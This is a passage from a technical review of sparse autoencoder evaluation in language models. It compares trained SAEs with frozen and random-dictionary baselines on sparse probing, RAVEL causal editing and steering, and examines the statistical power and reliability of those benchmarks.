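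With BatchTopK, the trained SAE beats the best frozen version by 0.029 at layer 12 (standard error about 0.017), 0.048 at layer 19 (about 0.028) and 0.014 on Llama (about 0.035). None of these differences would be convincing by itself. JumpReLU has the smallest gap of the six, 0.002 at layer 12, and the largest, 0.077 at layer 19. The largest gap is 2.6 standard errors and is the only one that passes Korznikov and colleagues' significance test.

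The six gaps are stronger evidence when taken together. The trained SAE scores higher in all six cases, by an average of 0.033, with a standard error of about 0.011 if we treat the gaps as independent. Picking the best of several frozen versions after seeing the scores also helps the baselines, because the best score may be partly luck. The average gap is 0.044 against the Soft-Frozen Decoder alone and 0.083 against the Frozen Encoder. Korznikov and colleagues compared the trained SAE with each frozen version separately and found a significant advantage for the trained SAE in 21 of 30 comparisons. Learning seems to improve top-1 probing slightly. After subtracting 0.5 from each accuracy, the Frozen Encoder's score is about 69 per cent of the trained SAE's, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder's is about 84 per cent.

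In their clearest example of a tie, the Frozen Decoder with BatchTopK and the trained SAE both scored 0.70 at an L0 of 225. Each score comes from one seed, and at an L0 of 160 the trained SAE's score varied by 0.026 between seeds. A single SAE's top-1 score also changes when researchers repeat the evaluation, and Chanin estimates that two single scores must differ by 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful.

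The gaps are wider with five latents. At layer 12 with BatchTopK, the trained SAE scored 0.849 and the best frozen version 0.797, a difference of about three standard errors. At layer 19 the scores were 0.900 and 0.829, so the best frozen version made 71 per cent more errors. The average gap over the six rows is 0.047. Korznikov and colleagues describe the top-5 gaps as modest and take them as evidence against the idea that groups of latents carry meaning where single ones do not. But the trained dictionaries' lead grows when the probe can combine latents, which is some evidence for that idea. One possible reason for the growth is that a single latent misses so many texts that it limits the scores of good and bad dictionaries alike.

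Better reconstruction does not ensure better probing. At layer 12 with BatchTopK, the Soft-Frozen Decoder reconstructs the activations much better than the covariance-matched Frozen Decoder, but its top-5 accuracy is lower (0.723 versus 0.797). The Frozen Encoder also scores slightly higher than the Soft-Frozen Decoder, at 0.731, even though the Soft-Frozen Decoder's encoder can learn any directions it needs. At layer 19 with JumpReLU, the Soft-Frozen Decoder scores higher than the Frozen Decoder (0.858 versus 0.825). Letting the atoms learn a little therefore does not seem to improve probing consistently.

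### Probes on the activations themselves

Comparing a trained SAE with the frozen baselines measures how much learning the atoms, or the encoder's directions, adds to the score. It cannot show whether an SAE is useful for detecting concepts, because one can also train a probe directly on the activations. An SAE computes its code from the activation, so the code cannot contain information that the activation lacks. At best, the code makes the activation's information easier for a classifier to learn from, which should matter most when the training data are poor.

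In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 binary classification datasets, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents with the largest mean differences between the two classes. The competing probes were trained directly on the activations, using logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees or small neural networks. They scored each probe by AUC, the same metric that Heap and colleagues call AUROC.

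In their "quiver of arrows" method, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the probe with the best validation score on each dataset and then measured it once on test data. They chose by validation score because trying many SAE probes and reporting the best test score would have favoured the SAEs. They then compared the results with and without SAE probes among the options. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

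They then made the training data worse in several ways:

- For scarce data, they used as few as 2 training examples.
- For class imbalance, they let positive examples make up anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of the data.
- For label noise, they flipped up to half of the training labels.
- For covariate shift, they changed the test texts in eight datasets, for example by translating them.

On average, SAE probes did not meaningfully improve performance when data were scarce or imbalanced. Under label noise and covariate shift, the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression on the activations. The SAE probe did worse under label noise and often did worse under covariate shift.

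One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 after they were translated into French. It did not fire on the French phrase at all. Sparse probing on English text would have given this latent a near-perfect score as a detector of the concept, although it detects the English phrase.

Separate test data do not protect against a flaw that the training data share. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, one latent had an AUC of 0.82 but mostly fired on full stops and other punctuation. The AI-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a latent for an irrelevant difference like this. Kantamneni and colleagues also found the flaw using logistic regression on the activations, so finding it did not require an SAE.

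They did find one case where SAE latents helped. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a panel of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, a single latent agreed with the panel more often than logistic regression on the activations did, although the two were about equally accurate on the full set. A classifier with one input is less able to fit wrong labels, which may explain part of this advantage.

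How a probe combines tokens also affects the comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues normally used only a text's last token, and SAE probes then won on 2.2 per cent of datasets. SAE probes won on 19.6 per cent of the 60 datasets tested when they could use each latent's highest value over the whole text while the competing probes still used only the last token. Their share fell to 8.7 per cent when the comparison included a competing probe that learns how much weight to give each token.

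Comparing an SAE with frozen baselines is a different test from comparing it with a probe on the activations. A trained SAE can beat every frozen version, as it does at layer 19, and still add nothing to such a probe. Losing to the probe also doesn't show that the SAE has learned the wrong atoms. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage, since logistic regression can already find a good direction for any one concept.

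A probe on the whole activation has many more inputs than a top-1 or top-5 probe. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) removes that difference by using the same labels to choose single coordinates and single SAE latents. The coordinates lie along axes from a singular value decomposition, a standard way to find perpendicular directions. Across nine model-task pairs, SAE latents did not improve on these coordinates. In *SAEBench*, by contrast, every SAE clearly beat the ordinary coordinates of the residual stream. An SAE's apparent advantage can therefore depend on which axes represent the raw activations.

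The advantage of ordinary probes under covariate shift also has limits. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) finds that linear probes fail on new combinations of familiar concepts when there are more concepts than dimensions. The earlier example with two features in one dimension, $h = f_1 - f_2$, shows how this can happen. If the two features never occur together in the training data, the rule $h > 0$ detects $f_1$ perfectly on that data. But when both are on, $h$ is 0 and the rule misses $f_1$. SAEs also fail on such combinations, and the paper proposes searching for a sparse code for each input instead of relying on a trained encoder.

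## Why random dictionaries do well on causal editing

Causal editing measures whether someone can use a dictionary to change one fact in a model's output without changing related facts. Automated interpretability and sparse probing scores depend only on the codes, but an edited code has to pass through the decoder before it reaches the network, so an editing score also depends on the atoms. As we should expect, random atoms do worse here. Only the Soft-Frozen Decoder, whose atoms can turn up to 37 degrees from their random starting directions, matches a trained SAE.

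### One edit, step by step

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the standard benchmark for such edits. It covers several attributes each of cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Korznikov and colleagues used the shorter *SAEBench* version, which keeps the country, continent and language of cities, and the country of birth, field and gender of Nobel laureates.

An edit that should move Paris to Japan works like this:

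1. Run the model on a prompt about Paris, such as "Paris is in the country of", and on one that mentions Tokyo. Take the activation at the last token of each city's name.
2. Encode both activations with the SAE, which gives a code $z^P$ for Paris and a code $z^T$ for Tokyo.
3. Copy some of Tokyo's latents into the Paris code. A mask $m$, with an entry of 0 or 1 for each latent, determines which ones: $z = (1-m)\odot z^P + m\odot z^T$.
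4. Decode $z$, put the result in place of the Paris activation, and let the model finish the prompt. The edit succeeds if the answer is Japan.
5. Use the same mask on a prompt such as "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be French.

The cause score is the share of edits after which the model gives Tokyo's value for the target attribute. The isolation score is the share of answers about the other attributes that keep the correct value for Paris, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is

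$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation}).$$

If 60 per cent of edits change the country as intended and 90 per cent of the other answers survive, the score is 0.75.

### What a trained mask can do with random atoms

Unlike the SAE, the mask is trained with labels. *SAEBench* trains it on 7,000 examples, half rewarding changes to the target attribute and half rewarding preservation of the others, and then tests it on 3,000 more. For an SAE of the size Korznikov and colleagues used on Gemma-2-2B, the mask has 73,728 adjustable entries. Huang and colleagues had instead chosen the latents with a linear classifier, which finds latents that predict an attribute whether or not they influence the answer.

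Compared with the plain reconstruction of Paris, the edit adds

$$\sum_{j:\,m_j=1} (z^T_j - z^P_j)\,d_j$$

to the activation. The sum can have many terms, and only the total has to point in a useful direction. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ran this procedure for the country of a city on three SAEs with 65,536 latents each, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The masks selected 12,900 latents in a ReLU SAE, 3,654 in a Matryoshka SAE and 2,828 in a TopK SAE. Between 40 and 59 per cent of these were active in fewer than eight of the contexts studied, so many of them probably did little. Even so, more than a thousand remained in each SAE, and a successful edit gives no reason to call any one of them the country latent.

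A rough calculation shows how a mask can produce a selective edit from random atoms. It ignores sparsity, takes each latent's value to be the inner product of its atom with the activation, and assumes that country and language lie along perpendicular directions. How far copying a latent moves the activation along the country direction depends on the square of its atom's component there, which varies a great deal between random atoms even when none of them points close to that direction. Copying only the half of the latents whose atoms have the largest country components produces 93 per cent of the movement along the country direction that copying every latent would, but only 50 per cent of the movement along the language direction.

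The advantage shrinks if an attribute takes up more dimensions. If the country takes up ten, the best half of the atoms supply 67 per cent of the movement in the country dimensions and still 50 per cent of the movement for the language. RAVEL's cities have 158 values for the country, so one dimension is unlikely to be enough. Sparsity also makes selection harder because it leaves fewer latents to choose from. At an L0 of 160, usually no more than about 320 are active on at least one of the two cities. We should expect random atoms to permit some selective editing, but less than atoms that already separate the attributes.

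The number of active latents also matters. *SAEBench* reports unexpectedly high RAVEL scores for SAEs with an L0 above 400, and suggests that very sparse codes force several concepts into one latent. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, the Soft-Frozen Decoder with BatchTopK scored 0.73 at an L0 of 160 and 0.78 at 320. More active latents may also help by giving a mask more pieces to combine.

### The frozen baselines' scores

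Like the sparse probing table, this table uses three seeds at an L0 of 160 and the better version of the Frozen Encoder and the Frozen Decoder.

| Site and architecture | Fully trained | Soft-Frozen Decoder | Frozen Encoder | Frozen Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma layer 12, BatchTopK | 0.720 ± 0.049 | 0.728 ± 0.038 | 0.641 ± 0.027 | 0.562 ± 0.027 |
| Gemma layer 12, JumpReLU | 0.722 ± 0.046 | 0.739 ± 0.038 | 0.623 ± 0.024 | 0.591 ± 0.027 |
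| Gemma layer 19, BatchTopK | 0.512 ± 0.011 | 0.509 ± 0.010 | 0.492 ± 0.002 | 0.493 ± 0.002 |
| Gemma layer 19, JumpReLU | 0.511 ± 0.012 | 0.509 ± 0.009 | 0.494 ± 0.002 | 0.493 ± 0.002 |
| Llama layer 16, BatchTopK | 0.533 ± 0.015 | 0.519 ± 0.009 | 0.492 ± 0.005 | 0.491 ± 0.005 |
| Llama layer 16, JumpReLU | 0.527 ± 0.012 | 0.521 ± 0.012 | 0.498 ± 0.007 | 0.485 ± 0.003 |

The 0.73 versus 0.72 comparison in the abstract of Korznikov and colleagues' paper uses the Soft-Frozen Decoder at layer 12 with BatchTopK. The difference before rounding is 0.008, with a standard error of about 0.036, so the data are consistent with a tie or with a gap of several points in either direction. Averaged over all six rows, the trained SAE and the Soft-Frozen Decoder differ by 0.000.

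The baselines with a fully frozen part usually score below the trained SAE. At layer 12 with BatchTopK, the Frozen Decoder is 0.158 lower, nearly five standard errors, and the Frozen Encoder is 0.079 lower. Korznikov and colleagues found a significant advantage for the trained SAE in 20 of their 30 comparisons, but in none of the six with the Soft-Frozen Decoder. Of the other 24, the four without a significant advantage are all at layer 19 with JumpReLU.

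In Korznikov and colleagues' results, the editing score distinguishes trained atoms from random ones, at least at layer 12, but not from the partly learned atoms of the Soft-Frozen Decoder. Even when those atoms could move at most 18 degrees from their initial directions, the tightest limit tested, they closed three quarters of the gap in score between fixed uniform atoms and the trained SAE. The paper's conclusion that editing scores cannot distinguish learned representations from "random vector coverage" is broader than these results support.

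The order of the two weaker baselines also suggests that the atoms matter. At layer 12 with BatchTopK, the Frozen Decoder is better than the Frozen Encoder at sparse probing, which uses only the codes, but the Frozen Encoder, whose atoms are learned, is better at editing. Reconstruction quality cannot explain the editing result, because the covariance-matched Frozen Decoder reconstructs better but scores only 0.554 on editing.

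### The score of an edit that changes nothing

At Gemma's layer 19 and Llama's layer 16, the scores in the table all lie between 0.485 and 0.533. An edit with no effect would score about the same, which suggests a reading other than a near-tie between learned and random dictionaries. After such an edit, the model still answers that Paris is in France, so the cause score is 0 (unless the two cities happen to share the value). It also still answers that Parisians speak French, and since the benchmark mostly keeps prompts that the model answers correctly, the isolation score is close to 1. The average of the two scores is about 0.5.

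Several results in the original paper come close to this case. Huang and colleagues trained masks on the neurons of Llama2-7B to change individual attributes, and two of these masks changed almost nothing. The mask for a laureate's year of birth had an isolation of 98.6 per cent and a cause of 0.3 per cent, for a score of 49.5. The mask for the size of an object had an isolation of 98.0 per cent and a cause of 2.0 per cent, for a score of 50.0.

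The model answered 94 to 97 per cent of the selected prompts correctly, so making no edit would have scored between 47 and 49. The SAE scored 48.6 on new entities and 46.8 on new prompts, about the same as no edit. Replacing the whole activation scored about 40, because this changes every attribute. A dictionary can therefore score below 50 even if its edits have large effects.

In *SAEBench*, even an empty mask changes the activation, because the edited version is the decoder's output alone, without the part of the original that the SAE failed to reconstruct. (Adding that part back often lowered the score by about 0.02.) If the reconstruction is bad enough to disturb the model's answers, isolation falls and no mask can restore it. This probably explains why the covariance-matched Frozen Encoder, which is the worst at reconstruction at Gemma's layer 12, also has the lowest scores there, 0.400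 with BatchTopK and 0.423 with JumpReLU.

The Llama baseline that failed in the sparse-probing tests, a covariance-matched Frozen Decoder with JumpReLU, measures the floor almost directly. If its latents never fire, Paris and Tokyo have the same empty code and the decoder returns the same constant vector for both, leaving a mask nothing to copy. This baseline scored 0.485 ± 0.003, the same as the uniform Frozen Decoder at the same site, which worked normally and explained 0.291 of the variance.

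If the failed baseline had a cause score of zero, its isolation score was 0.97. Llama-3-8B must then have answered nearly every question correctly even though a constant had replaced the activation at the end of the city's or laureate's name. The necessary information had probably already moved to later tokens in earlier layers. *SAEBench* describes this for a spelling task, where removing latents at the source token no longer has an effect in later layers. The depth of this transfer evidently varies, because Huang and colleagues also edited cities at layer 16, in Llama2-7B, and their best method changed the target attribute more than half the time.

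On Llama, the trained BatchTopK SAE scores 0.048 above 0.485, the Soft-Frozen Decoder 0.034 above, and the other two baselines 0.006 or 0.007 above. If isolation stayed at 0.97, about 10 per cent of the trained SAE's edits succeeded, compared with about 7 per cent for the Soft-Frozen Decoder and 1 per cent for the others. At Gemma's layer 19, every Frozen Decoder and Frozen Encoder score was between 0.491 and 0.494, although their explained variance ranged from 0.40 to 0.59, which suggests a floor of about 0.49 there. On the same assumption, about 4 per cent of the trained SAE's edits would succeed. None of the dictionaries could edit much at either site, so these results do not show that random dictionaries edit as well as trained ones.

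Layer 12 of Gemma gives the informative comparison. Measured from 0.5, the Frozen Encoder with BatchTopK gains 64 per cent as much as the trained SAE, and the Frozen Decoder gains 28 per cent as much. The Frozen Decoder's edits may be somewhat better than its 28 per cent suggests, since its worse reconstruction probably lowers its baseline score. We cannot tell, because Korznikov and colleagues report only the average of cause and isolation. A supervised method that learns a rotation of the activations along with the mask scored 0.87 in *SAEBench*. If the same maximum applies here, the trained SAE is also well short of what is possible.

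### Two bases, one edit

Even a perfect score would not identify the atoms. Distributed alignment search, one of the supervised methods in Huang and colleagues' comparison, learns a subspace and copies the source's whole component in it. If the rows of $W$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the edited activation is

$$(I - W^{\top}W)\,x + W^{\top}W\,x'.$$

Replacing $W$ with $RW$, where $R$ is any rotation within the subspace, leaves the edit unchanged because $(RW)^{\top}(RW) = W^{\top}R^{\top}RW = W^{\top}W$. The edit therefore depends on the subspace but not on the choice of axes within it.

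For example, say the country is encoded in the first two of three coordinates, and the vectors are $(1,3,2)$ for Paris and $(5,1,7)$ for Tokyo. Copying Tokyo's first two coordinates into the Paris vector gives $(5,1,2)$. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees within that plane, the country part is $(2.83,-1.41)$ for Paris and $(4.24,2.83)$ for Tokyo. Copying both of Tokyo's values and rotating back also gives $(5,1,2)$. The model receives the same vector in both cases, so the cause and isolation scores must be the same, whichever axes the model itself might use.

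Copying a single coordinate would distinguish the two descriptions. Copying only the first gives $(5,3,2)$ in the original axes but $(2,4,2)$ in the turned axes. A mask that can select both coordinates can avoid this difference. Tests on single latents, such as Li's comparison of the effects of removing matched latents from different seeds, are stricter.

RAVEL does test whether the subspaces for different attributes are separated. If an atom points halfway between a country direction and a language direction, copying its latent changes both attributes, which lowers the isolation score unless other latents cancel the change in language. A high score is therefore evidence that some group of latents separates the country from the other attributes in the test. SAE edits also differ from the formula because the encoder is nonlinear and the atoms are not perpendicular, so two dictionaries will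 rarely produce identical edits. But to score the same, their edits only need to be similar enough that the model gives the same answers.

*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) compares four public SAEs with a baseline of neurons, the individual coordinates of an activation. Chaudhary and Geiger trained masks to change a city's country without changing its continent, or the reverse. The SAEs struggled to match the neurons, and none came close to distributed alignment search. Few researchers would consider the neurons GPT-2's true features, but a mask can edit facts through them at least about as well as through SAE features.

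Hoang and colleagues tested individual latents from the RAVEL masks by removing one at a time in many contexts and recording how the model's output scores for the next token changed. Few latents produced the consistent direction of change that we might expect from a self-contained unit for one fact. Latents selected for a city's country had more orderly effects than latents for copying or rule-following, but their effects usually spread over several directions.

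### Steering with one latent

Steering uses a single latent, so it relies more heavily on a single atom. The user fixes the latent at a high value while the model writes, hoping the text will include the latent's concept. *AxBench* (2025) found that simple baselines did better than SAE steering. Prompting, which means asking the model to include the concept, worked best.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, call their reply a partial rebuttal. They argue that poor labels and poor choices of latents had held the SAEs back. They matched latents of SAEs on Gemma-2-9B with the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, instead of using automatic descriptions. They kept the 50 best matches for each site and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent, whereas *AxBench* had used one strength for all. A language model rated the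 output from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the instruction and including the concept, and the overall rating was the harmonic mean of the three.

On several of the sites, SAE steering then came close to LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, but stayed below prompting. Part of the improvement may come from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher with the new labels. But the gap between steering and prompting on the concept rating mostly closed, which easier concepts alone would not explain. Jørgensen and Hansen had also filtered the latents by their measured effect on the output, and removing this filter made only a modest difference.

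The dispute is about how useful SAEs are for steering, and neither side tested a random dictionary. An atom can steer the network without being one of its features. If the atom's cosine with an effective direction is 0.6, a push of length 1.67 along the atom moves the activation by 1 in the effective direction and by 1.33 in unrelated ones. The concept might well appear in the text, but the unrelated movement could make the writing less fluent. Running the Frozen and Soft-Frozen Decoders on AxBench would show how much fluency is lost.

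## What a tie with a random dictionary shows, and which tests can do better

A near-tie between a trained SAE and a frozen baseline has at least three possible explanations. Training may have found no real features. It may have found real features that the test cannot detect. Or the test may work as intended but measure recoverability, which both dictionaries have. For example, when the axes were turned by 45 degrees in the earlier example, one latent was enough to label every point correctly, although neither atom matched a feature.

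Training on a real network does find something, so the first reading is wrong if taken literally. Trained SAEs reconstruct activations better than every frozen version. In Li's study of image models, some latents had nearly the same effect as their match in another trained SAE, but none did when the second SAE had a random decoder. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights, the atoms that recur in nearly every run almost disappeared. Training may still find real structure but describe it with the wrong atoms, which is a weaker form of the first reading.

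The other two readings fit different tests. At Gemma's layer 19 and on Llama, hardly any edits worked with any dictionary, so the editing score could not have detected better atoms. Automated interpretability scores do not use the atoms. Sparse probing fits the recoverability reading better, since even random directions carry some information about most concepts. A tie with the Soft-Frozen Decoder may also mean that both SAEs learned useful directions, because the Soft-Frozen Decoder's atoms can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a feature.

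### How the conclusion changed

In the first version of their paper, from February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues came close to the first reading. They reasoned that SAEs that learn meaningful features should outperform baselines with random parts. Since the baselines scored about as well, they concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". This inference also assumes that the metrics score the network's own features higher than other useful directions, and that the baselines can't learn those features. The first assumption is doubtful for all three metrics, and the second for the Soft-Frozen Decoder.

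The revised abstract, also used in the listing for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, is about the metrics instead. In it, Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics "are insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features". The three headline comparisons are unchanged, but the claim about synthetic data is narrower. The February abstract said that SAEs recover only 9 per cent of the true features, and TopK's much better result appeared in an appendix. The new abstract says that three of the four architectures recover 7 to 9 per cent. The revision also adds significance tests and a protocol for other researchers. The change is partly one of emphasis, because the February version already warned that evaluation practices might be insufficient and said it was not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm.

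The newer conclusion, that a high score does not guarantee meaningful features, needs less evidence. One dictionary that scores well without such features is enough, and it can be a different dictionary for each metric. The headline figures come from two baselines. The Soft-Frozen Decoder scores 0.87 on interpretability and 0.73 on editing, and the covariance-matched Frozen Decoder scores 0.69 on probing. At the same layer, the Soft-Frozen Decoder scores 0.66 on probing and the covariance-matched Frozen Decoder scores 0.55 on editing. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every metric, so the figures do not show that a random dictionary could replace it.

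Picking the best baseline after seeing the results also makes the gaps look smaller. If the five frozen versions were equally good at probing and each average had a standard error of 0.015, the highest-scoring one would look about 0.017 better than it was. That is more than half of the 0.029 gap between the trained SAE and the best baseline.

### What three seeds can establish

The significance tests compare the trained SAE with five frozen versions, for two architectures at three sites, which makes 30 comparisons per metric. The trained SAE is significantly better in 41 of the 60 comparisons for top-1 probing and editing. Korznikov and colleagues describe the non-significant gaps in probing and editing as roughly a quarter of the total, but 19 of 60 is nearly a third. If no gaps existed, we would expect about three significant results by chance, so 41 is strong evidence that learning helps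 on average. The comparisons are not independent, though, because each group of trained SAEs is used in five of them. The tests also seem to leave out top-5 probing, where the gaps are larger.

A non-significant gap is weak evidence that two methods are equal, because small experiments often miss real differences. Suppose the true gap in probing accuracy is 0.05 and each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.03 across seeds. With three seeds per method, a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level would detect the gap only about a third of the time.

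Confidence intervals show how large a difference the data allow. On editing at Gemma's layer 12, the Soft-Frozen Decoder leads the trained SAE by 0.008, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.09 to 0.11. The trained SAE scores only 0.22 above the 0.5 that an edit with no effect would get. The data are consistent with the Soft-Frozen Decoder's gain over 0.5 being two fifths smaller than the trained SAE's, or nearly half larger.

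An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin $m$, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and then tries to reject the hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large. If $\hat\Delta$ is the measured difference and SE its standard error, the test establishes equivalence when

$$|\hat\Delta| + t\,\mathrm{SE} < m ,$$

where $t$ is the one-sided 5 per cent critical value, or 2.13 for two groups of three seeds. This amounts to requiring that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lie between $-m$ and $m$. For the editing comparison the left side is 0.084, and for top-1 probing against the best Frozen Decoder it is 0.065. Only someone willing to ignore differences of that size could call these results equivalent.

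A margin of 0.04 on editing would be a little under a fifth of the trained SAE's gain. If the two methods were equal, a test with this margin would need about 22 seeds of each to show equivalence four times out of five. Korznikov and colleagues report that one SAE takes about 12 hours to train on a single A100 graphics processor, so the experiment would need about 530 processor-hours, which many research groups could easily run. Comparing the two methods seed by seed might reduce the number of seeds needed, because all versions share their initial weights and data order, but the published averages and standard deviations are not enough to make that comparison.

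### Chanin's audit of the benchmarks

A larger experiment would still depend on the quality of its metrics. Chanin audited six of the tests in *SAEBench*: sparse probing, sae-probes, automated interpretability, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). Sae-probes is a newer form of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. In SCR, researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men, then remove the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. In TPP, they remove the latents that matter most to a classifier for one class and check that classifiers for other classes still work.

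To measure noise, Chanin scored the same SAE from Gemma-2-2B five times with different random seeds. Two SAEs scored once each must differ by about $3.93s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, for the difference to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The factor is large because five scores give only a rough estimate of the noise. The threshold is 0.035 for top-1 probing, 0.012 for top-5 probing, 0.016 for automated interpretability and 0.004 for RAVEL.

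The interpretability threshold is for 1,000 sampled latents. It would be about 0.036 for the 200 that Korznikov and colleagues used, so the differences between 0.90 and 0.87 or 0.88 are below the threshold and could be noise.

Averaging several scores per SAE lowers the threshold, but by less than Chanin states. The paper gives thresholds of about $1.6s$ for three scores and $1.0s$ for five, but its formula gives about $2.3s$ and $1.5s$. For top-1 probing, the formula's thresholds correspond to gaps of 0.020 and 0.013.

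Rescoring an SAE also cannot replace retraining it with different seeds. For top-1 probing at layer 12, the standard deviation is 0.009 when the same SAE is rescored and 0.026 across the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained with different seeds. Rescoring noise therefore explains only about an eighth of the variance between seeds. The gap is larger on RAVEL, where the standard deviation is 0.001 for rescoring and 0.049 for retraining. A RAVEL difference of 0.01 can show that one SAE scores higher than another, but it is very weak evidence about which training method is better.

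Chanin then scored four quite different SAEs at 28 points during training, which ran for 1.5 billion tokens per SAE. Scores on sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL all rose as training went on, so these tests respond to learning. SCR and TPP scores fell during training when the tests removed many latents, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. For the two BatchTopK SAEs, SCR fell even at its standard setting of ten latents.

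Chanin measured how well each test separated the four SAEs by dividing the spread of their average scores by the typical fluctuation between checkpoints of one SAE. The ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes, 4.2 for top-1 probing, 2.6 for RAVEL and 1.8 for automated interpretability.

A harder experiment used four similar Matryoshka SAEs, each trained with three seeds. The four versions differed only in how many nested groups each training step included. Differences between versions accounted for 5 per cent of the variance in top-1 probing, while training seeds accounted for 71 per cent. A different version scored highest with each seed. This would often happen by chance if the four versions were equal, but a researcher who used only one seed would not have noticed that the winner changed. Of the 34 scores, 7 reliably separated the versions. Four of these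 were reconstruction measures, and the other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL.

The third part of the audit used SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five architectures and compared their benchmark scores with the average cosine between matched atoms and features. When the task was to detect whether a feature was active, the rank correlation between top-1 probing accuracy and the average cosine was 0.70. In a control using features too rare for a dictionary of this size to be expected to learn, the correlation was 0.01. Sparse probing therefore tracks how well an SAE matches the true features, although it never uses the atoms. This is presumably because training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together.

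But the probing score saturates with 16 latents, where nearly every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on single features even though the average cosines ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The control was also less reassuring on two variants of the data, in which features were active more often or varied more in strength. On these variants, probing scores for the supposedly unlearned features correlated with the average cosine at 0.67 to 0.73, perhaps because other latents carried information about those features.

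SCR and TPP did worse. At the standard setting, TPP had almost no correlation with the average cosine. On SCR, a perfect dictionary, with the true atoms and codes, scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics. Chanin could not test automated interpretability or RAVEL, because the synthetic data contain no text and no network to edit. How well those two scores track true features is therefore still unknown, even though two of the three headline ties depend on them.

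Chanin also ran all six tests on the two damaged SAEs mentioned under sparse probing, one with shuffled atoms and one with random weights.

| Test | Trained SAE | Atoms shuffled | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
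| SCR, ten latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, ten latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling makes no difference to the first three tests, as expected, because they use only the codes. On these tests, the random SAE's lead over guessing is about a third smaller than the trained SAE's. The RAVEL score falls to 0.29 under both kinds of damage, well below the 0.5 that an edit with no effect would score, because the damaged SAEs return activations that the network cannot use. This shows only that the decoder must suit the encoder, although Chanin counts it as a pass for RAVEL. All the Soft-Frozen Decoders and nearly all the other frozen versions meet that condition. The TPP result is weaker than Chanin suggests, since the trained SAE's score has a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs.

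Neither Chanin nor Korznikov and colleagues trained frozen baselines on data with known features. Doing so would help separate the three readings. If the Soft-Frozen Decoder matched a trained SAE on probing but its atoms were much further from the true features than the SAE's, the tie would reflect recoverability. If its atoms were about as close, the two dictionaries would have learned about equally well.

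### Tests that could separate the readings

Korznikov and colleagues now recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE train all three frozen baselines on the same data with the same settings, and score them on every metric used to argue that the SAE's features are meaningful. They also recommend using several seeds where possible and interpreting the gap on each metric separately. The comparison shows how much the learned encoder or decoder adds to a score. It is most useful if the researcher chooses the main baseline in advance and also reports the score of a dictionary that does nothing.

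*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares an SAE with a random dictionary of the same width and sparsity on 16 results, under a rule fixed beforehand. The SAE had to be significantly ahead on at least 12 to support the title's claim. If the random dictionary was within noise on 8 or more, the paper would instead credit the method's success to sparse codes that give more weight to rare latents. Nalagatla and colleagues report an interval for the difference in accuracy between an SAE on the language model Gemma 3-4B and an untrained dictionary, which they took directly from the weights that turn the model's last activation into token scores. With one latent, the untrained dictionary was less accurate by 0.054 ± 0.028, so the test detected an advantage of training. With 50 latents, the two were level.

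Comparing a latent with matched random latents is a narrower test of whether it matters more than others in the same SAE. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* applies this test to a small network that forecasts implied volatility, the amount of future price movement that option prices suggest. The usual methods found five families of concepts that were stable across seeds, and probes on the codes explained between 27 and 49 per cent of the variance in four quantities. The study then overwrote single latents and compared the effects with those of random latents. The family that describes how an option's strike price compares with the current price had an effect 4.49 times the random baseline. The other families had no more effect than random latents, although the codes contained information about them.

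This design can detect when the codes contain a concept but the network hardly uses it through that latent. It does not compare dictionaries, because the random latents come from the SAE under test. A random dictionary could also pass if a few of its atoms happened to have large effects.

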